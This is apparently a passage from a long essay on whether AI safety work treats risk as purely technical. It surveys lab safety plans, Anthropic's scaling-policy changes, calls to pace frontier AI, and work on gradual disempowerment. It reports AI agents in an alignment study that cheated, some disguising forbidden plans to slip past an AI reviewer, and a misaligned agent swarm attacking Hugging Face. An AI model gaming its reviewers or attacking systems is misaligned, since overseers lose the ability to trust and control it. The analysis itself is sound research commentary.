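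The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this was a good candidate for one such measure and thanked OpenAI for publishing its scores. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from letting a model reason in steps, and that outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

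On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, even for "perfectly aligned AI", on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. In 2023 OpenAI had described alignment as the way to control a superintelligence. Its leaders now say people might lose control even if alignment succeeds. They also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

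This is evidence against the inevitability version, since they have named a condition under which they wouldn't build it. But they haven't said what would count as surrendering control or who would judge, and in the same statement they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Both men are executives, so their views are weaker evidence about alignment researchers than those of Leike, Pachocki or Christiano.

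OpenAI's stated strategy is no longer mainly technical if one counts what it asks of governments and competitors, but its own work still is. It is building an automated researcher, monitoring its models and strengthening its defences. Some division of this kind is natural, because a company can do that work without anyone's permission but can't pass a law. The proposed limits on superintelligence also combine social and technical questions. Altman and Brockman think society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but their suggested test for passing the first limit is whether developers can monitor their models. Altman wrote on X that monitoring and alignment would be the constraints for now and that society would have to decide "soon", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits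 and what part governments would play.

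## Technical plans and political commitments at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In March 2023, Anthropic published a strategy that allowed for the possibility that nobody could align a superintelligence. Four months later, OpenAI set itself a deadline for aligning one. Anthropic's founders, who had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, expected AI to keep improving quickly but did not claim to know whether anyone could make it safe.

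### Three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described two dangers. The first, which Anthropic called the technical alignment problem, was that an AI more competent than human experts might pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. The second was that rapid progress might disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power within and between countries. Anthropic thought this disruption could be catastrophic in itself and would make careful work on AI harder.

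The company then set out three scenarios for how hard it would be to build advanced AI that is safe:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with these.
- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks, look for safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread them.
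- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques had failed and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems.

Anthropic added a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might halt AI progress while researchers kept working on safety.

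Anthropic's plan does not fit the strong version of the charge, that the alignment community treats AI risk as a purely technical problem. In the pessimistic scenario there is no technical solution, and what remains of the plan is to persuade governments. The optimistic scenario is even better evidence against the charge, because Anthropic expected "structural" risks, such as shifts in power, to be among the biggest that remained even though alignment is close to solved in that scenario.

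The plan's weak point is how Anthropic would find out which scenario it was in. Anthropic conceded that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed, so it wrote that it should act as though it might be in the worst one unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

Meanwhile, Anthropic went on building frontier models. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that nobody would believe a warning about large models without evidence from them. These are reasonable arguments for having a safety-minded lab at the frontier if the frontier will advance anyway, which Anthropic assumed. It said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". A company that trains frontier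 models is partly responsible for the outcome it anticipates, so the charge of treating AI development as inevitable fits this part of the strategy well, even though the same document names a condition for not building.

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in his notes on the document that it did not discuss incentives. He wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. He also found nothing on whether other labs would adopt Anthropic's safety work or how the company would deal with governments. Anthropic did mention competitive races as a danger, but it said much less about being in one itself.

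### The promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would soon make a commitment that outsiders could check: to develop more capable models only if it could meet safety standards. That September it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the thresholds at which a model would need stronger safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

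Anthropic's promise to pause was evidence against the claim that the alignment community treats AI development as inevitable, but the pause would have done little more than buy time. It would have ended when Anthropic's engineers finished the safeguards, regardless of what anyone else thought about the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do itself, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic also committed to publishing a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of its plans and regular risk reports, with provision for outside reviewers. Version 3.4, from July 2026, kept all of these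 parts.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as an attempt to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It defended dropping the promise by arguing that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its place at the frontier and its ability to do safety research there. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, though many people had understood the policy as a way for the company to bind itself.

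In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) valued the roadmap and risk reports but pointed out that they still relied largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequately replacing them. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep.

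That defence seems right as far as it goes, but it is uncomfortable because a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and it would hurt because rivals press ahead. The revision makes the inevitability version harder for Anthropic to answer. It doesn't support the strong version, because Anthropic made the change in response to a failure of coordination between companies, which no safety technique would fix.

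### The automated researchers of August 2026

In August 2026, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic published the most direct test so far of Jan Leike's hope that AI systems could do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults in language models and asked them to find training methods that would reduce each one:

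| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it otherwise treats as false |
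| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of success and misses the user's aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI checked each agent's code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small open model, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

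Each method was scored by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark closes three-quarters of the gap, because (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the scores on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

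The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor.

In the full results, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points, although Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, states that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. Those drops passed the capability check because the samples were so small that it caught only falls of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that a model is unchanged.

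For comparison, 28 human researchers produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the scores and passed the check on capabilities. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

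The contest was uneven because the humans submitted a proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at frontier labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better. The agents still have a serious cost advantage. At Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

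A smaller experiment came closer to what Leike had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After this work, the early version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received all of that training.

In all these tasks, somebody had already noticed the fault and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that people find hard to judge. If a failure is new, or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test, the agents have nothing to work on. Other failures may show up only when an AI works on its own for days, which would make experiments on them slow. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where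 feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether the fixes survive heavy training on other tasks.

Thirty-nine of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Mostly the agents re-ran a method hoping for a lucky score, though some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. But these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a system with a stronger drive for high scores might tamper with the scoring itself.

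*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect worse results on the harder problems, even from an AI that isn't trying to sabotage anything. Training that rewards work for satisfying reviewers leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Those mistakes may not look like human ones, and some of the arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. People could then combine many results, even correct ones, and become far too confident that a system is safe. Researchers at Arcadia Impact already had trouble of this kind, according to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each of their automated runs produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and people who read through the logs often misunderstood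 what had happened.

The study is good evidence that AI can cheaply repair narrow, well-measured faults, which Leike's critics might not have predicted. It is weak evidence about aligning a superintelligence. People also still choose what to measure, as Chen and colleagues intend. "Social bias" in the study means, among other things, how a model describes men and women in reference letters. The framing trap still applies, because an employer could use a model that does well on that test to make unfair hiring decisions.

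### Amodei asks for a slowdown

In 2016 Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda of five engineering problems. Ten years later he was asking for limits on how fast companies, including his own, improve their models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind that September. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process that could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

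He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access to check its safety practices and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

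Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Of the three steps, this is the only one that doesn't slow anything down, because evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping to a speed limit only after somebody has set one.

Amodei also explained why he had opposed a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used it to advance alignment. This is almost exactly the time-buying version of the case for a pause. He also overlooks the regulators, auditors and liability rules that the Future of Life Institute had asked for, which legislators could have started work on however capable the models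 were. He adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that time for public deliberation would be good, but he gives this far less attention.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautioned that neither had endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would not address Amodei's main worry, because a model that a company never releases can still help to build the next one.

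Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Some readers thought the essay was marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale. That may have been part of it, but telling investors that its product could escape control doesn't obviously help a company sell shares.

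### What the evaluators can see

By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly as the company's own risk assessment teams did. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, they had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could challenge in public without revealing what they covered. The biosecurity group SecureBio had less access and needed approval to publish.

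Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also choose who reviews them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but concluded that employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality". The arrangement still changes who can check the company's claims, which better alignment research would not have done.

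### Fourteen days

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, a few weeks after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace at the frontier generally. He wanted any federal law to let states go further and to keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied with the law. In 2024 Anthropic had wanted less enforcement before any harm occurred. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had described political institutions as slow, comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard.

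The speed limit is a waiting period after a company finishes a new frontier model, during which it could not use the model to improve the capabilities of the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but adopted 14 for Anthropic, as an experiment that the company might extend. As worded, Anthropic's rule still allows the model to do alignment research during that period. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November until January at the earliest, moved staff to security, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

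Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he was scathing, and thought that slowing to 85 was a more accurate comparison. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case Anthropic's waiting periods would add up to only twelve weeks.

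Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build AI safely, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included every country, which would separate his objection about China from his other two reasons.

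Amodei gives reasons for building AI, and he recalls that the question of whether to work on it at all haunted him before he founded Anthropic. It would therefore be wrong to say that he treated AI as inevitable without considering the alternative. But his promise to stop is looser than the one Anthropic made in 2023. Under the earlier promise, outsiders could at least compare a model's abilities with a published requirement. His depends on the company's leaders changing their minds, and nobody outside the company can tell when that has happened.

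### Google DeepMind's technical paper

Google DeepMind published its main technical plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. The paper is about 145 pages long. To someone who had read nothing else from the company, it would look like strong evidence for the critics' claim that the alignment community treats AI risk as a purely technical problem.

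Shah and colleagues divide severe risks into four kinds. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm its developers didn't intend, while mistakes are harms it causes unknowingly. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The paper covers only misuse and misalignment.

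Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes to counter misuse by looking for dangerous abilities early, restricting who can use them, watching for abuse, and protecting the model from theft. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with good aims, partly through scalable oversight, as in OpenAI's plan. In case this has failed, they also monitor and restrict the model, much as a company guards against an untrustworthy employee.

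Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves structural risks aside because a developer cannot remove them by improving its own model. Those risks call for norms and institutions instead. The paper, written by a team that does alignment research, thus identifies a whole category of catastrophe that alignment does not prevent. It gives that category very little space, which is a fair choice for a paper on technical safety, but such choices are also how a field comes to give these risks too little attention.

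The plan makes five assumptions about progress. Developers will continue to use roughly today's methods. AI abilities will not stop at the human level. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030. AI may speed up its own development. And abilities will grow without huge sudden jumps relative to the computing and research effort invested, so developers can test their defences on weaker systems first. The plan depends heavily on this last assumption, which is less reassuring than it appears, because steady progress per unit of effort can still be very fast in calendar time if AI supplies the effort.

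All five are forecasts about what will happen if companies keep developing AI. Shah and colleagues do not ask whether companies should. The inevitability version therefore describes the paper accurately, but it describes Rohin Shah less well because he signed the 2026 call for tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

In other work, Google DeepMind researchers have addressed the parts that the paper omits. Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe, who both contributed to it, had earlier helped write *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which considers four kinds of international body: one to build expert agreement about risks, one to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to spread access to the technology, and one to do safety research. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the company, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the central difficulty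 is to find fair principles for alignment that people with different moral beliefs can accept, which would remain a political problem even if the engineering were perfect.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues addressed the framing trap in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They want evaluators to test a system at three levels: what the model can produce, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society and institutions once it is widespread. They surveyed existing evaluations and found that most covered only the model. Such research doesn't bind the company that pays for it, and Google DeepMind has not published how much of its safety budget goes to each kind of work.

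Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a commitment. It sets levels of dangerous ability at which the company should strengthen its security and safeguards. But since February 2025 the company has warned that it may not adopt all these measures unless other developers adopt similar ones, arguing that some do little good if only one company adopts them. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

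## Safety research that treats AI risk as social and institutional

Google DeepMind's technical plan set structural risks aside because no developer can remove them by improving its own model. A smaller group of safety researchers studies those risks. One of them, David Krueger, helped plan the British taskforce's research. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a December 2023 talk to fellow safety researchers, he said that "AI safety is not purely a technical problem" (Krueger, 2023).

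### Safety is expensive, and everyone shares the benefit

One of Krueger's reasons is that safety measures have drawbacks for the companies that use them. His main example is keeping a human in the loop, so that people review what an AI system has done before it continues. An organisation may take weeks to discuss the results and make a decision that an AI could make in milliseconds. The faster and more capable the AI, the more a company loses by waiting.

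Many researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system aligned an "alignment tax". Krueger hates the term because it suggests that a company can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. He argues that much of the cost comes from finding out whether the system is safe.

He also used this point against the worry that a pause would create an overhang of unused chips. At some point a developer will take people out of the loop, and he expects the sudden gain in speed to have a much larger effect than spare chips could.

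Krueger's other main reason is that safety is a common good. A cautious developer bears the whole burden of its caution, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit of not going extinct, so developers spend too little on safety. Krueger imagined a system that would earn him a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He wanted to say he would turn the money down, but he said that if such systems exist, "we're probably all going to die very quickly". With about eight billion people alive, one such gamble would kill 8,000 people on average. If developers took it 700,000 times, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving.

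Krueger uses the term "ditch of danger" for a related problem, in which partial progress on alignment can make the world more dangerous. Nobody has much reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As its alignment improves, it begins to do valuable work, and developers then have a huge incentive to release it, even though nobody yet understands how it does the work or can trust it.

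A simple example with invented figures shows how a working alignment method could go unused. Two companies can each earn 10 units by releasing an AI system. Either can align its system with a method that everyone knows, but this costs 3 units in delays and checks. Each unaligned system adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company 20 units, so it costs each of them 2 units on average. The average results are:

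| | Company B aligns its system | Company B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A aligns its system** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 5, B gets 8 |
| **Company A doesn't** | A gets 8, B gets 5 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by one unit if it leaves its system unaligned, because it saves 3 units and loses only 2. The same is true of B. So neither company uses the method, and each ends up with 6 units instead of the 7 it would have had if both had used it. If everyone else would lose 1,000 units in the catastrophe, the two companies save 6 units between them while imposing an expected loss of 200 units on the rest of the world.

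A fine of 2 units for releasing an unaligned system would change both companies' choices, but engineers could also change them by making the alignment method cheaper. If they cut its cost from 3 units to 1, each company would use it even without a law. Krueger's point about checking is a reason to doubt that engineers can make the cost low enough for the most capable systems.

The result also depends on how much the companies fear a catastrophe. If each expected to lose more than 30 units, both would align their systems out of self-interest. Katja Grace's game about slowing down works similarly. But Krueger's billion-dollar gamble suggests that fear may not be enough, since people who want to live may still accept a tiny risk of death for a fortune.

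Krueger doesn't think alignment would be enough even if every developer put in the resources it takes. He asked his audience to imagine that everybody woke up a thousand times smarter. Many people would immediately exploit flaws in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. Roughly the same might happen if every user had an AI that did what they wanted, although society might adapt if the change came smoothly. If AI obeyed its developers instead, it would be as if only Sam Altman had woken up smarter, and power would be extremely concentrated.

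He concluded that humanity may have to forgo AI "to a significant extent for a long time" and should start preparing, so neither the strong version of the charge nor the inevitability version fits him. But he partly supported the critics on how research effort is allocated, saying that almost all the technical work people usually talk about did not support governance and that far more of it should. As far as he could tell, nobody in the safety community really understood AI ethics researchers, who had much of the relevant expertise.

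### Many people and many AI systems

Krueger had made a similar argument three years earlier with Andrew Critch, the critic of pivotal acts. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe the use of AI as delegation. In the simplest case, one person or one united organisation delegates a task to one AI system. But several people may share a system, one person may use several systems, or many people may use many systems. Critch and Krueger wrote that most technical research on catastrophic risk had dealt with the simplest case.

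They don't expect that case to last. Once someone can reliably delegate to a powerful AI, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about what to do with it. The creators can make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to reproduce it. A method for making one AI obey one owner would soon have to work in a world with many AIs and many owners. Großmann later warned that well-aligned systems in such a world can still do harm together.

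Perhaps people could manage this with ordinary diplomacy. Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing investors' trading programs helped cause the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and generals in the First World War had not worked out how to fight with machine guns and mustard gas. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but they think it wise to prepare for the worse one.

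Their preparations are partly technical. They want researchers to think "in technical detail" about what could go wrong when many people delegate to many AI systems, and about possible solutions. A critic could call this solutionism on a larger scale. Yet they also ask why anyone should build AI whose effects humanity could no longer stop, when humanity could build highly beneficial AI without that property.

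Critch later went further, arguing that whether any kind of technical safety research is good for humanity depends on who uses it. An AI that obeys its user or answers questions truthfully can help that user build a dangerous AI. Tools for understanding what happens inside an AI also help developers make more capable ones. Companies quickly put most advances in alignment into products, because customers want an AI that does what they ask. A researcher who wants to do good therefore needs a model of the society that will receive the work.

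One reader objected that it could make sense to work on obedience without worrying about how people will apply it. The reader argued that more obedience will help on balance if AI with badly specified goals is a much larger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people. That may be right, but anyone who compares those two dangers already has a rough model of who will use AI and how, which is what Critch asked for.

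Critch's essay is also evidence for the critics. He wrote that researchers badly want a field that is sure to help, so that they don't have to think about company ethics or geopolitics. He based this on about fifteen years of following the debate and thousands of hours of conversation, so he had presumably met people who thought this way. But someone can believe that alignment research always helps without believing that it is enough.

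Writing for the AI Objectives Institute, which researches AI's effects on institutions, Grietzer (2024) describes a view much closer to the strong version. The institute calls it the "Berkeley Model of Alignment", and it took shape at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley in the late 2010s. Under this model, an advanced AI agent either has human values or wants to take over, so teaching it human values is "effectively sufficient for a systematically good future".

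Grietzer rejects this view and wants both technical safety engineering and reform of the institutions that build and govern AI. He thinks the model has lost support among technical researchers but still influences how people discuss strategy. He doesn't quote anyone who held all of it, so his account can't show how common it was. By 2023, Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, was writing with Critch about society-wide risks. In one of their scenarios, companies automate to keep up with their competitors and increasingly trade with other automated companies. Eventually the companies no longer need people as workers or customers and have no business reason to protect them.

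### How people could lose control without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and three colleagues turned this scenario into a general argument about institutions. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's labour and intelligence to function. They think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

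In the United States, labour has earned around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Shops sell to ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by doing work that somebody needs. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, wages will no longer provide that money. Strikes will also lose their force, because employers will be able to replace the strikers with AI.

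Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken a government's dependence on its citizens in three ways:

- Governments need citizens who are productive enough to pay taxes, which gives them a reason to provide education and listen to voters. If most revenue comes from AI companies, that reason weakens. Some states that live off oil already show what can happen, because they can ignore much of the population while paying off the elite and the army.
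- Rulers need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or let the government fall. Automated forces would remove this check, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it grew.
- People write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use their own judgement in doing so. If AI takes over much of this work, the law may become too complicated for citizens to understand or use.

This can happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks, because companies and countries that keep people in charge can lose ground to those that don't. Efforts to protect people through one institution may also put more strain on another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone from the proceeds, citizens come to rely on the state when it no longer needs them.

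People might remain comfortable under such a system but have little say in it. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and many could no longer afford to live. Writing from outside the safety community, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to pass that goal on to its AI.

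Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions companies leave to AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind the rest. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and they directly deny the strong version by writing that methods of aligning individual AI systems "are not sufficient".

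But they describe the remedy as "aligning" whole societies. A year earlier, Grietzer had become wary of such language because it can suggest that designing good institutions means getting people to carry out a fixed set of goals.

### Would a few people stay in charge?

The main objection to the paper is that it doesn't explain how everyone could lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, goes through each institution in turn and argues that the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in control.

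One critic argues that even if wages disappear, some people will still own companies and land, and they can have AI invest their money for them. These owners will decide which films and books succeed because they will be paying for them. In the critic's view, the leaders of a few governments and AI companies will also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they are about to lose control, and so few people should be able to agree on a way to prevent it. The critic accepts that everyone could be disempowered even if researchers solved alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

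Kulveit replied that the argument holds even if AIs are aligned in the usual sense of doing what their developers want. Investors can keep their wealth only if a state enforces their property rights, so the objection relies on the state, rather than the economy, to protect them. He also doubts that the people nominally in charge of a large institution control it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but monarchs, who once had a great deal of say over the money, now have almost none. A government's AI might similarly serve the institution rather than its leaders, who would approve whatever the AI proposed.

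Another reader pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power gently. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. That example looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of control.

Another of the paper's authors suggested a mechanism that doesn't depend on kings. Leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. This is a reply to the claim that well-informed leaders would never give up control, though it is a guess about what they would choose.

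The paper's critics have the better case on total disempowerment, because the paper gives few concrete steps by which the last powerful people would lose their position. But this dispute matters less for the strong version of the charge, because the critic who wrote the notes also expects that most people could lose their influence while AI systems work as intended. Both sides therefore think alignment could succeed and still leave humanity with an enormous political problem.

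Some alignment researchers instead think aligned AI would solve the political problem too. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit reports hearing from them that "either future aligned AIs will solve it or we are doomed anyway". A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly thinks gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that a corrigible AI (roughly, one willing to let people correct it) would solve.

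This is a more sophisticated form of the strong version. These researchers recognize that society will face political problems after alignment, but they expect aligned AI to solve them. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit replies that this plan imagines an AI loyal to you personally. A company or a government is much more likely to build the first superintelligence, and weaker AI will already have changed what that organisation wants by then. On this argument, researchers still have to answer whom the AI would be aligned to, and they can't leave that question to an AI that doesn't exist yet.

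### What accident engineers say about AI

Engineers who study plane crashes and nuclear accidents have argued for decades that safety depends on institutions. Their discipline, system safety, owes much to the American engineer Nancy Leveson. They first list the losses that people want to prevent, such as deaths. Then they look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss, and either redesign the system so that these can't occur or add controls that bring it back to normal. A control can be a valve, an inspection, or a rule about who may cancel a launch. In this view, an accident means that the controls were inadequate, which can happen even when every part works as specified.

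Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply these ideas to AI. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, which liked to blame crashes on bad drivers. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts cases into two groups.) They describe six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry hasn't learned:

| Lesson | Past example | How it appears in AI |
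|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | NASA lost sight of the temperatures at which the *Challenger* shuttle was safe | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Constant hurry uses up safety margins | Soviet leaders rushed the building of nuclear plants | Companies believe they are in a race |
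| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a test exposed a weakness | Lawyers and publicists handle research on harms |
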